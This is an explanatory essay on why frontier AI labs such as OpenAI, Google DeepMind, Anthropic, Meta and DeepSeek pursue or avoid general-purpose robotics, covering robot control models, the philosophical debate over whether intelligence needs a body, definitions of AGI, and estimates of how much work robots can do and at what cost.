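# Why frontier AI labs pursue or avoid general-purpose robotics

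## What counts as general-purpose robotics, and where does each lab stand?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, mainly on text, code and images. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best-known examples. A general-purpose robot can do many tasks in many places. Frontier labs disagree about whether to work on such robots, and OpenAI has started and stopped more than once. The disagreement involves an old question about whether intelligence needs a body and a practical one about how a lab should use its computers and researchers.

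Most robots at work today do one job. Engineers give a welding arm in a car factory a fixed path, and the arm repeats it thousands of times on parts that arrive in the same position. If a door panel arrives ten centimetres out of place, a simple arm welds the wrong spot. A robot that clears tables in different homes can't follow a fixed path, because the plates are somewhere new each evening, some glasses are half full, and there may be a toy among them.

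A robot's shape doesn't determine how general it is. Many companies make humanoids, robots with roughly human bodies, because homes and factories already suit that shape. But a humanoid that runs through a scripted routine is closer to the welding arm than to the table-clearer. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Elon Musk, whose carmaker Tesla is developing a humanoid called Optimus, criticized rival demonstrations on these grounds in October 2026. A cheap arm bolted to a desk, by contrast, counts as fairly general if its software can take on tasks that nobody prepared it for.

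"Embodied AI" is a wider term than "general-purpose robotics". *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) uses it for AI models that control any device able to act in the physical world, including driverless cars and drones. A driverless car is embodied AI but not a general-purpose robot, because it has only one job.

### How a robot clears a table

Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot to clear a dining table. Its cameras take pictures of the table, and sensors measure the angle of each joint. A planner turns the instruction into steps: stack the plates, carry them to the sink, throw away the napkins, leave the vase alone. For each step, a program called a policy uses what the robot senses to choose its next small movement, perhaps two centimetres forward with a slight tilt of the wrist. A motor controller calculates how hard each motor must push and corrects errors as the arm moves.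 Then the cameras take new pictures and the policy runs again.

These stages run at very different speeds. The robot can take several seconds to plan because the dirty plates won't move in the meantime, but if a plate starts to slip, it has only a fraction of a second to tighten its grip. Policies therefore need to produce new movements at least several times a second, and motor controllers typically run hundreds of times a second. Roboticists distinguish slow high-level planning from fast low-level control. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, borrows terms from psychology for the same split, calling the planner "system two" and the controller "system one".

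Researchers first used language models in robotics as planners. In April 2022 Google researchers released SayCan, a system in which a language model broke a household task into short steps. To clean up a spill, for instance, the robot would have to fetch a rag and drive to the spill. The model's general knowledge helped it choose a rag rather than a placemat, for example. But separate software had to turn "pick up a rag" into arm motion, and Williams recounts that this was the bigger obstacle in many real tasks.

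A year later Google researchers found a way to make a language model produce the motion as well. They took an existing model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model, or VLA: a model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Written as a function, it is a policy of the form

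action = π(camera image, instruction)

where the action is a short list of numbers giving the position and rotation of the gripper at the end of the arm. RT-2 came in several sizes, from 5 to 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest was the most capable, but it needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. That is enough to move a banana across a table and too slow for many tasks that need quick hands.

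A world model does a different job from a policy. It predicts how a scene will change, including in response to an action:

next scene = f(current scene, action)

Given a picture of a glass on a table and a proposed push, a world model might predict that the glass slides or tips over. A robot can use such predictions to compare several movements before making one, and engineers can use them to produce practice material for a policy. Video generators contain something similar, because producing a realistic video of a falling glass requires some implicit model of falling. Shao reports that at the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers expected to build their robotics on models such as Sora, the company's video generator. Some robotics companies now work on "world action models", which both predict the scene and choose the movement.

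In direct control, a general model receives the camera image and the instruction and outputs the positions to which the gripper should move, without a trained robot policy. Ordinary software then converts those positions into joint angles. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, has beaten specialised robot models on some tests this way. But Williams describes it pausing for seconds at a time between movements, so a table-clearing robot controlled this way would stack plates acceptably but fail to catch a falling one. Astra is also far too large to run on the robot itself, so Zeyu Shen, a Princeton doctoral student whom Williams interviewed, expects robots to need a small local model for when the internet connection fails.

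Some arrangements fall in between. *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), from the Chinese research newsletter 未尽研究, describes how a team under Jim Fan, director of robotics research at the chipmaker Nvidia, used Astra in three roles. In the first, Astra output the robot's actions itself. In the second, it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which supplied tools and a running record of what had happened. In the third, it supervised a specialised robot model. Only the third role falls outside direct control, because that trained model still makes the movements. The article also describes a variant of supervision, common before Astra, in which a VLA proposes each action and a general model accepts, edits or replaces it.

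One source of training data for robot policies is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Each recording gives the policy an example of how to move in a particular situation. The work is slow because an hour of recording takes an hour of somebody's time. OpenAI began building a robot-data laboratory in San Francisco in February 2025, and by January 2026 it had about 100 data collectors working in three shifts, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026).

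The main alternative is simulation. A policy practises in a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, where thousands of attempts can run at once and nothing breaks. But no simulator matches reality exactly, and a policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors. OpenAI showed one way to address this with its robot hand Dactyl, which learned in simulation to turn a block in its fingers (2018) and then to manipulate a Rubik's cube (2019). 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, explains that the team kept changing the simulated physics, including the friction and the weight of objects, so that the policy had to cope with conditions it had not met before. The real hand kept working, with some fumbles, while researchers put a glove on it, tied some of its fingers together and prodded it with a toy giraffe.

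A third, more expensive way to collect data is to have real robots practise. Lambert reports that Tesla has no fleet of robots collecting data as its cars do, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy.

### What a lab can do about robots

A lab can enter robotics by building robots, which is the most complete commitment because it involves motors, gears, factories and repairs. Among Musk's companies, Tesla has gone furthest, though it is not a frontier lab. Musk's general models, the Grok series, come from xAI, now part of SpaceX. Tesla has started early production of Optimus in Fremont, California, on a line designed for a million robots a year, but Musk says reaching that rate will take at least another year. The hand is among the hardest parts because its fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive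 constant wear. Early production does not yet mean large numbers, and Tesla's third-quarter report gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Musk's latest date for large-scale production is around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*.

Meta has also built a prototype humanoid robot for the home with Fourier, a Chinese robotics company, and is working on a second version. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the project, cited in The Information's *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push*.

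A lab can instead train robot models and leave the bodies to other firms. It still needs robots to test on and data to train with, but it doesn't need a factory. Google DeepMind is the clearest case among the frontier labs. In early 2025 it moved from the RT series to Gemini Robotics, which uses Google's general Gemini models both to control movement and to reason about physical scenes. Gemini Robotics 2 followed in 2026 and extends this to whole-body control, in which one system coordinates the legs, trunk and arms. Several Chinese developers also train specialised robot models, including Alibaba (the Rynn series) and ByteDance (GR). In May 2026 Meta acquired Assured Robot Intelligence, a startup that makes AI models for robots, and put the team into its main AI research division, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026).

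Investment and partnership cost less and commit a lab to less. OpenAI invested in the humanoid maker 1X in 2023 and agreed in 2024 to develop models with another, Figure, which ended the arrangement in February 2025. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab known for its open-weight language models, is now the most active investor of the group. In August 2026 it put 140.8 million yuan (about $20 million) into the stock-market listing of Unitree, a large Chinese robot maker. The two companies also signed a memorandum under which they plan to develop embodied AI together. When terms are equal, DeepSeek will prefer Unitree's robots and Unitree will prefer DeepSeek's model-training services. On 3 December DeepSeek took about 1.25% of a Shanghai company founded in August, whose registered business includes robot development. 智东西's *DeepSeek悄悄投了一家机器人新公司* (2026) gives the details and also reports two DeepSeek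 job advertisements that mention embodied AI. The advertisements are better evidence that DeepSeek means to do some of the work itself, since such a small stake gives it very little control.

Finally, a lab can improve its general models and let others connect them to robots, which may require no robotics staff. The models don't have to control the robots. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to generate simulated environments and training data whether or not it ever controls a robot in daily use. Universities and companies already combine labs' models with their own hardware. For example, Meta's *Reimagining Independence* describes the University of Pittsburgh's use of Meta's AI models in assistive robots.

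Anthropic belongs in this group, though it runs its own robot experiments. Since August 2025 its Frontier Red Team, which probes what the company's models can do, has tested Claude on a Unitree robot dog and a DJI drone. According to 未尽研究, the tests are meant to measure how close Claude is to operating such machines from start to finish, and the team does not train Claude specially for them.

A lab can take several of these approaches at once. OpenAI is developing a humanoid and relies on its general models for much of the robot's intelligence, and Meta builds hardware and trains robot models.

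### Positions in December 2026

| Company | Current position | Main course | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Is developing its own humanoid, with a first public demonstration planned for 2027; folded its separate robotics team into other groups in November 2026 | Build robots; improve general models | Shao |
| Google DeepMind | Develops the Gemini Robotics models, most recently for whole-body control | Train robot models | 宋; 未尽研究 |
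| Anthropic | Tests Claude on other firms' robots and drones, without special training | Improve general models | 未尽研究 |
| Elon Musk's companies | Tesla is in early production of Optimus and plans deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027 | Build robots | Lambert; EconoTimes |
| Meta | Is working on a second prototype of a home humanoid and has a robot-model team in its main AI division | Build robots; train robot models | The Information; Bloomberg Government |
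| DeepSeek | Holds stakes in Unitree and younger robotics firms, and is recruiting for embodied AI | Invest and partner | 智东西 |

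## Does general intelligence need a body?

A lab that skips robotics assumes that it can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual or economic work, without robots. The usual objection is that intelligence needs embodiment, a body that senses and acts in the physical world, but people can mean very different things by this. Some hold that nothing can think without a body. Others accept that a machine might think without one but doubt that it can acquire common sense without physical experience. Still others claim only that a system that can't do physical work shouldn't be called AGI. Experiments with babies can provide evidence about how a learner acquires common sense, but they can't settle how AGI should be defined.

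### Can anything think without a body?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case that intelligence needs a body in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI programs of the time consisted largely of explicit facts and rules, and Dreyfus argued that people don't rely on these to find their way around a room. Someone who wants to sit down notices the chair and ignores the wallpaper, because people have legs that get tired and bodies that fit chairs. A program has no such needs, so its programmers must list which facts matter, then which facts matter for deciding that, and so on without end. In the 1992 edition, Dreyfus extended the argument to neural networks, which learn from examples. He argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a body like theirs.

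In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols get their meaning. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find only more characters in each entry, and would never learn what any of them refers to. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises his proposed solution, in which a system first learns from its senses to tell things apart and sort them into categories. The names of those categories then have meaning, and the system can build the rest of the language by combining them. In Harnad's example, someone who knows horses and stripes can understand "zebra" as a striped horse without ever seeing one.

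*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, points out that Harnad's 1990 argument concerned only symbolic AI, which is built from explicit rules, and that Harnad hoped a hybrid with neural networks would solve the problem. Researchers have since argued over whether the argument applies to language models. Xie and Alanwar review the dispute in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Emily Bender and Alexander Koller hold that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, and that a model can learn many of those relations from text.

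Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots based on similar doubts. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that engineers must ground an intelligent system's representations in the physical world by connecting it to sensors and motors. Such a robot would hardly need an internal description of its surroundings, because it could keep looking at them. A robot called Herbert collected empty drink cans from office desks this way. Its can finder steered it up to a can but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to search when it sensed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert would therefore also take a can that a person handed to it.

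Brooks also based an argument on the timeline of evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish about 550 million years ago. He dated humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago, less than a thousandth of the time since life began, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. Sensing and moving therefore took nearly all of that time to evolve, and Brooks inferred that language and reason are fairly simple once an animal can sense and move. He considered the objection that symbols were the breakthrough and engineers can start with them, but answered that symbol-based mobile robots performed worse than physically grounded ones.

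That answer was persuasive in 1990 but is much less so now. Language models started with symbols, and they pass bar exams and write working software. GPT-6 Astra has also beaten specialised robot models on some tests without robot training for those tests. Brooks called the hypothesis empirical, so it is fair to judge it by such results. If thinking means doing work of this kind, a system can think without a body. Brooks has not abandoned his position, however. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a recent post in which Brooks returned to a 2011 paper defending embodied intelligence.

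Harnad's argument is harder to defeat because it concerns meaning, and a model might do every task well while its words meant nothing to it. *Language Writ Large* (2024), his discussion of language models, still distinguishes a machine that matches people only in conversation from one that also matches them in interacting with physical things and whose words are grounded in those interactions. But if the ungrounded machine does the same work equally well, a lab that wants capable models has no practical reason to ground it. A weaker point in Brooks's favour is that people with bodies wrote the text on which language models train, so the models may depend on other people's physical experience.

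Another argument is that people do part of their thinking with their bodies. Robohub's *why intelligence requires both body and brain* gives the example of experienced Tetris players, who play faster and better by rotating the falling shapes on the screen to see where they fit, instead of only imagining the rotation. This is a good reason to give a model an environment to act in, but not much of a reason to give it a robot body, since the shapes are on a screen. A coding agent gets similar help from its environment when it runs a program, reads the error message and tries again.

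### Does common sense require physical experience?

Babies provide the most direct evidence that acting in the world helps a learner understand it. Smith and Gasser argue in *The Development of Embodied Cognition* that intelligence emerges as an agent senses and acts, and they describe experiments that support this view.

When researchers put a toy under a box with an opening on one side, nine-month-olds retrieve it more easily from an opaque box than from a transparent one. With the transparent box, they reach straight for the toy and hit the wall. Titzer, Thelen and Smith gave eight-month-olds either opaque or transparent buckets to play with at home and tested them a month later. The babies who had played with transparent buckets quickly found the opening, while the others still failed. Smith and Gasser explain that the babies had learned by touch which faint visual cues mean that a surface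 is solid.

In another experiment, a researcher hides a toy under one lid several times, letting the baby find it each time, then hides it under a second lid while the baby watches. Babies of eight to ten months usually reach for the first lid again. They stop making this mistake at about the time they begin to move around by themselves. Researchers put some babies in wheeled walkers three to four months before they would normally have started moving around, and those babies also improved early.

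Both results suggest that physical activity speeds up learning, but not that it is the only way to learn. As Smith and Gasser describe the bucket study, no group only watched someone else play, so the effects of touch and sight are hard to separate. Smith and Gasser also note that blind children use other senses to develop spatial concepts comparable to those of sighted children, and that language lets children learn about things they could never experience directly.

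People often cite Moravec's paradox for the same conclusion, but it is a different argument. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could get computers to play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but could barely give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Like Brooks, he explained this by evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine movement and very little time to refine abstract thought. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a modern version of the argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that language models can pass the bar exam, but no machine can learn to drive in 20 hours as a 17-year-old can, or clear the table and fill the dishwasher on the first attempt as a ten-year-old can.

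The paradox concerns which tasks are difficult, so it gives a lab reason to expect that household robots will take longer than exam-passing models. It is not evidence that a model must learn to clear tables before it can reason about law. If anything, it counts against that idea, because legal reasoning came first.

### The bytes a four-year-old sees

LeCun's other argument is numerical. In the same interview, from 2024, LeCun estimated that a large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words) at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the flow through the optic nerve at about 20 megabytes a second. The child's total is then

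16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

or almost 60 times as much as the text. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing the physical world and interacting with it.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the inputs, and LeCun has changed them. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a version in which the child takes in one megabyte a second and the model reads 10¹⁴ bytes of text. In that version, the child sees about 0.6 × 10¹⁴ bytes, less than the model reads. LeCun used it again in 2026, after leaving Meta to found AMI, a company that develops world models. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that, despite the headline, LeCun described the two amounts as about the same.

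Neuroscientists' estimates vary even more. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 megabits a second or less, which is 12.5 megabytes. Xie and Alanwar cite about ten megabits a second for the human retina, and *The restless brain*, a neuroscience review, gives only one megabit. Multiplying each rate by the same 16,000 hours gives these totals:

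| Visual data per second | Source of the rate | Total by age four | Compared with 10¹⁴ bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megabytes | Lex Fridman Podcast | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 12 times as much |
| 12.5 megabytes (upper limit) | Zheng and Meister | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 7 times as much |
| 1.25 megabytes | Xie and Alanwar | 7.2 × 10¹³ bytes | 0.7 times as much |
| 1 megabyte | Economist Writing Every Day | 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes | 0.6 times as much |
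| 0.125 megabytes | *The restless brain* | 7.2 × 10¹² bytes | 0.07 times as much |

The highest estimate is 160 times the lowest, so the child may have taken in far more than the model or far less.

The number of bytes a child receives is also a poor measure of how much the child learns. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives megabytes every second and learns almost nothing. Zheng and Meister give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to edges that ran in a narrow range of directions, and all that visual experience gave them about two bits of information about their environment. Zheng and Meister estimate that people can take in and use only about 10 bits a second. At that rate, someone who studied day and night for a century would acquire less than four gigabytes.

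That figure probably understates what a body learns. Xie and Alanwar report that Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) notes that the 10 bits count only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, while much of the complexity of behaviour can lie in the body, its reflexes and its sensory feedback. A robot needs much of this uncounted complexity to keep hold of a wet plate.

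A child born blind receives none of the visual data in LeCun's argument but still acquires common sense, so common sense can't depend on that data. Blind children do have touch, hearing and movement, so their example leaves open whether some physical experience is needed.

A lab may not need robots even if LeCun is right that text alone will never be enough. He told Fridman that intelligence must be grounded in some reality, but that the reality could be simulated. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), LeCun describes eight-month-olds who repeatedly throw toys from their high chairs to test whether everything falls, which supports the case for learning by acting. But he then gives astronomy as a case where people built something close to causal models by observation alone, because they couldn't experiment on planets. AMI trains on video, and LeCun says its models can already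 detect when something physically impossible happens on screen. There is also plenty of video of the world, but few recordings of robots' movements.

### What models can learn without bodies

People learn a great deal about the physical world through language. Xie and Alanwar review studies in which people born blind judged the shape, size and texture of animals much as sighted people did. The two groups differed mainly on colour, though the blind participants understood equally well why objects have the colours they do. Models trained only on text also learn some of this knowledge. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry number in a shared codebook. A model can learn from text how the entries relate, for example that glass is more fragile than steel, but it has to infer what glass looks and feels like.

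Images fill some of that gap, though less reliably than one might expect. Xie and Alanwar cite studies in which vision-language models got simple visual questions wrong and often answered without using the image.

Training on robot data doesn't guarantee that a model will connect words to things well either. Xie and Alanwar tested a robot policy in scenes where only the spoken or written instruction showed which task to do, and it completed the right task on 97% of trials. They then swapped the instruction in scenes where the arrangement of objects had always revealed the task during training. The policy completed the newly requested task on 0% of trials, because it had learned to rely on the arrangement and ignore the words. A second family of policies followed the swapped instruction 28% of the time. A lab that buys robots hoping to give its models common sense could therefore be disappointed.

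These results refute the broad claim that a learner needs its own body to acquire common sense about the physical world. The narrower claim that a system needs feedback from its own movements to learn some physical skills holds up better. These skills depend on force, touch and timing, which people rarely write down because they can't describe them. A model can learn from a recipe book to hold a plate firmly, but not how to change its grip in the tenth of a second after the plate starts to slip. The feedback can come at least partly from a simulator, as it did for OpenAI's robot hand Dactyl. The need for this feedback matters to a lab that wants robots to work, but much less to one that wants models to write software or do research.

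### Does AGI have to include physical work?

The remaining claim is about the definition of AGI. A system that outdoes experts at everything a person can do at a computer, but can't pick up a cup, would count as AGI under some definitions but not others.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) would count an AI without a body as AGI if it has the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person. The definition deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch because it is meant to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. The paper's target is human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI", so a system could meet the definition without being able to do most jobs.

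*Levels of AGI*, a framework Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2023, also holds that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI, with the reservation that embodiment might be necessary to acquire the world knowledge some cognitive tasks require. In that case, a lab would need robots to train its models, even though nobody would test the finished system on physical work.

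The company's later framework is less clear on this point. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties and compares a system with a sample of adults on each. One faculty, "generation", is the ability to produce outputs, such as speech, text, motor movements and computer control. How much motor movements count would depend on the scoring. The simplest method the paper mentions combines the results of all the tasks within a faculty, so a system that writes very well could score highly on generation even if it moves very clumsily. The paper treats speed of response separately, although robots often depend on it.

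Other researchers make physical work part of the goal. *Physical AI* (2026) defines "physical AGI" as a system that acts effectively across tasks, places and bodies, and learns what it lacks without engineers redesigning it for each task. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) proposes five levels modelled on those for self-driving cars, from robots that do a single task to robots with humanlike understanding. LeCun rejects the word "general" because he considers human intelligence specialised, and he points out that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess.

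OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists this as one of several types of definition, alongside those based on cognitive tasks or the ability to learn.

| Definition | Would the system that can't pick up a cup qualify? |
|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI* | Yes |
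| *Levels of AGI* | Yes, though it would be less general than one that could |
| Burnell and colleagues | Possibly, depending on how evaluators score movement |
| *Physical AI* (physical AGI) | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Only if most valuable work can be done at a computer |

The charter's answer comes down to a multiplication. Let *s* be the share of economically valuable work that people can do at a computer, and *p* the share of that work at which the system outperforms them. Without robots, the system meets the definition only if

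*s* × *p* > 0.5

If 60% of economically valuable work is non-physical and an AI system outperforms humans at 90% of that work, it outperforms them at 54% of the total. OpenAI could then reach AGI, as its charter defines it, without building robots. If only 45% of the work is non-physical, even a system that outperforms humans at all of it falls short until it can do some physical work. The charter doesn't specify whether to count work by wages, jobs or tasks, and each method could give a different percentage. By this definition, OpenAI's need for robots depends more on how much of the economy's work is physical than on the nature of intelligence.

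## How much of the economy depends on robots?

The most detailed estimate of how much of the economy's work is physical comes from Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (30 September 2026). Physical tasks take up 46% of US working time, according to a Korean news report on the study (최, 2026, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*). Counted by hours, an AI without a body would have to outperform people at about 93% of the remaining 54% to reach half of all work (0.54 × 0.93 ≈ 0.5), roughly the threshold in OpenAI's charter definition of AGI. Some of that remaining work may also be out of its reach, because not all non-physical work happens at a computer. For example, a manager usually settles a quarrel between two employees in person.

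Supporters of robotics also make an economic case that doesn't depend on the charter. They argue that physical labour is an enormous market, and that physical labour will hold back growth even if AI does all other work.

### How Anthropic measured what robots can do

Anthropic's researchers started with about 19,000 tasks that make up some 900 US occupations. To calculate each task's share of national working time, they estimated how long workers spend on it and weighted the result by how many people hold the job. For each physical task, they asked where today's robots could do it: only in a place designed for robots, such as an assembly line; also in an orderly workplace with people in it, such as a warehouse; or even somewhere unpredictable, such as a street. Their "robot exposure index" counts a task as exposed if robots can do it in at least one of these settings.

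The index counts any autonomous physical machine that senses and acts as a robot. InternetUA's *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* (2026) explains that this includes automatic car washes and warehouse arms, but not surgical systems that a doctor steers. Most machines in the index are therefore very different from the table-clearing robot.

Anthropic estimates that robots can do 74% of physical work, or 34% of all working time. No current robot can do the remaining physical work, which takes up 12% of working time. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, but nursing and general repair are not, because robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled conditions. Exposed workers are more likely to be men and tend to have less education and lower pay than others.

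The 34% figure is a poor guide to demand for general-purpose robots. About two-thirds of it is work in spaces built for robots, where single-purpose machines fit best, according to *Physical AI: The Economics of Putting Robots to Work*, by the investor Chamath Palihapitiya. That leaves roughly 11% of working time in places that people also use, and some of that is driving, which driverless cars would do. Demand for general-purpose robots would have to come from the rest of that 11%, from the 12% that no robot can do yet, or from assembly-line work they could do without anyone having to redesign the building.

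A robot that can do a task may also be far from ready to do it commercially. Rivière and Denain, who reviewed robots' performance for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that companies use robot navigation commercially, for example to deliver food in several cities, but do not use robots commercially for most industrial and household tasks. They warn that a task can look solved in a demonstration when robots still fail at it often in daily use.

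The index has weaknesses of its own. *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026) points out that Anthropic used its model Claude to analyse the jobs and to rate times, abilities and costs, and that Claude sometimes inferred what robots could do from similar tasks. Nobody measured the 34% in real workplaces. Anthropic also sells language models but not robots, so it has a commercial interest in how the two compare.

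Its historical findings suggest slow progress. Each year, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that they previously couldn't. At that rate, they would take about 34 years to learn half of what remains. Over the past 50 years, wages and employment have fallen more in jobs more exposed to robots, but this correlation doesn't show how much of the decline robots caused, because many factories also moved abroad in those decades.

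### What robots cost

Anthropic compared a worker's pay with the yearly cost of getting the same amount of work from robots. 中村 lists the main costs as purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. Robots were cheaper for only 0.3% of US work. In a workforce of about 160 million, that equals roughly half a million full-time jobs.

Packing is one of the few occupations where robots can compete on price, and they can do 97% of its tasks. Robots with cameras can weld, but welders also move large parts, climb ladders and inspect the finished joints. 최 reports that automating all of this work would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

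Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year. If that continues, the share of work for which robots are cheaper will grow very slowly:

| Fall in robot costs | Share of US work for which robots are cheaper | Time needed at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | Already reached |
| 20% | 0.8% | About 7 years |
| 70% | 10% | About 40 years |

If costs fall 3% a year, about 30% of today's cost would remain after 40 years (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30). In Anthropic's fastest scenario, which Palihapitiya describes, costs fall up to four times as fast and robots reach 10% of work around 2040.

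An AI lab could plausibly speed this up. Anthropic measures cost per unit of work, so a robot that works faster or needs less supervision counts as cheaper even if its price stays the same. Doubling a robot's speed through better software could cut the cost of each unit of work by as much as half, a drop that would take 23 years at 3% a year. Past trends mostly describe robots with much weaker software than today's, so the 40-year projection is best read as assuming that AI makes no unusual difference to robotics.

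Estimates of the present cost also vary widely. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, which Minevich (2026) wrote with the venture investor Navin Chaddha, argues that a multitrillion-dollar market depends on the answer. Over a 2,000-hour working year, those rates come to $4,000 and $70,000. At the lower rate a robot would cost less than almost any American worker, while at the higher rate it would cost more than most warehouse workers earn. Venture investors have reason to emphasise how large a market might become, so the estimate of market size deserves less weight than the hourly costs.

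### What investors are buying

Investors are funding robotics long before most robots make economic sense. Robotics startups raised a record $33 billion in the first half of 2026, and humanoid startups had raised $11.9 billion in the year to late November, according to figures Palihapitiya cites from the data firms PitchBook and Dealroom.

Most robotics revenue so far comes from machines built for a single task. Palihapitiya's examples are Intuitive's surgical robots, which brought in about $10 billion last year, Symbotic's warehouse systems ($2.8 billion) and Anduril's defence machines ($2.2 billion). Intuitive's business is the largest of the three, but its machines aren't robots by Anthropic's definition because surgeons steer them.

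Humanoids are a tiny business by comparison. At its planned rate of a million robots a year, Tesla's Fremont line would match worldwide 2025 sales of full-size humanoids in under three days, which implies that fewer than about 8,300 were sold. Travis Kalanick thinks humanoids suit small-scale tasks in places built for people and that industry needs specialised machines. His industrial AI company, Atoms, received a $1.7 billion investment led by Andreessen Horowitz. Musk and Kalanick each have a product to sell, so neither is neutral.

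Forecasters have been wrong about household robots for decades. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) collects predictions of when such robots would arrive. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst put the real market for personal robots ten years away, and in 2005 South Korea's information minister predicted one in every Korean household by 2020. These errors are a reason to distrust confident dates, including those from Tesla and its rivals, but they don't prove that current forecasts are wrong, because earlier robots lacked models that could follow an ordinary spoken instruction.

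### Why physical work could become the bottleneck

A more theoretical argument for robots is that physical work will limit growth once AI has automated all other work. Suppose a company needs 100 hours of work to supply and fit a kitchen: 54 hours of design, quotes, ordering and invoices, and 46 hours of fitting. Its staff work a total of 100 hours a week, so they complete one kitchen a week. AI then takes over all the office work at no cost, and the office staff retrain as fitters. With all 100 hours now spent on fitting, the company can complete 100 ÷ 46 ≈ 2.2 kitchens a week. However good the AI becomes, the company can't complete more until something speeds up the fitting.

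More generally, if a share *b* of necessary work can't be automated and the rest becomes free, output can rise to at most

1 / *b*

times its former level. The kitchen company has *b* = 0.46. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point about single jobs in May 2026. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, quotes Amodei's remark that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". With *b* = 0.1, each worker could produce up to ten times as much.

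Anthropic estimates that about 80% of working time in the US economy is exposed to robots, language models or both. Robots can do 34%, which leaves roughly 46% exposed only to language models. That happens to equal the share of physical work. The remaining 20% or so is highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack.

| What machines do | Work left for people (*b*) | Highest possible output, compared with today |
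|---|---|---|
| Language models do the 46% exposed only to them; no robots | 54% | 1.9 times |
| AI does all non-physical work; no robots | 46% | 2.2 times |
| AI does all non-physical work; robots do 10% of working time | 36% | 2.8 times |
| Language models and robots do everything exposed to either | 20% | 5 times |
| AI does all non-physical work; robots do all they can today | 12% | 8.3 times |

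Perfect office AI could roughly double output without robots. Adding robots with today's abilities would raise the limit to more than eight times current output, if they were cheap and worked everywhere. The scenarios in the last two rows are a long way off, because Anthropic includes tasks that robots can do only in special settings and mostly at a higher cost than human workers.

### How firm is the limit?

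The calculation assumes that people can change jobs. If the kitchen company automates its office and its designers can't learn to fit cupboards, the company saves money on office staff but still completes one kitchen a week. The gain could therefore be much smaller than 1/*b* in the short run.

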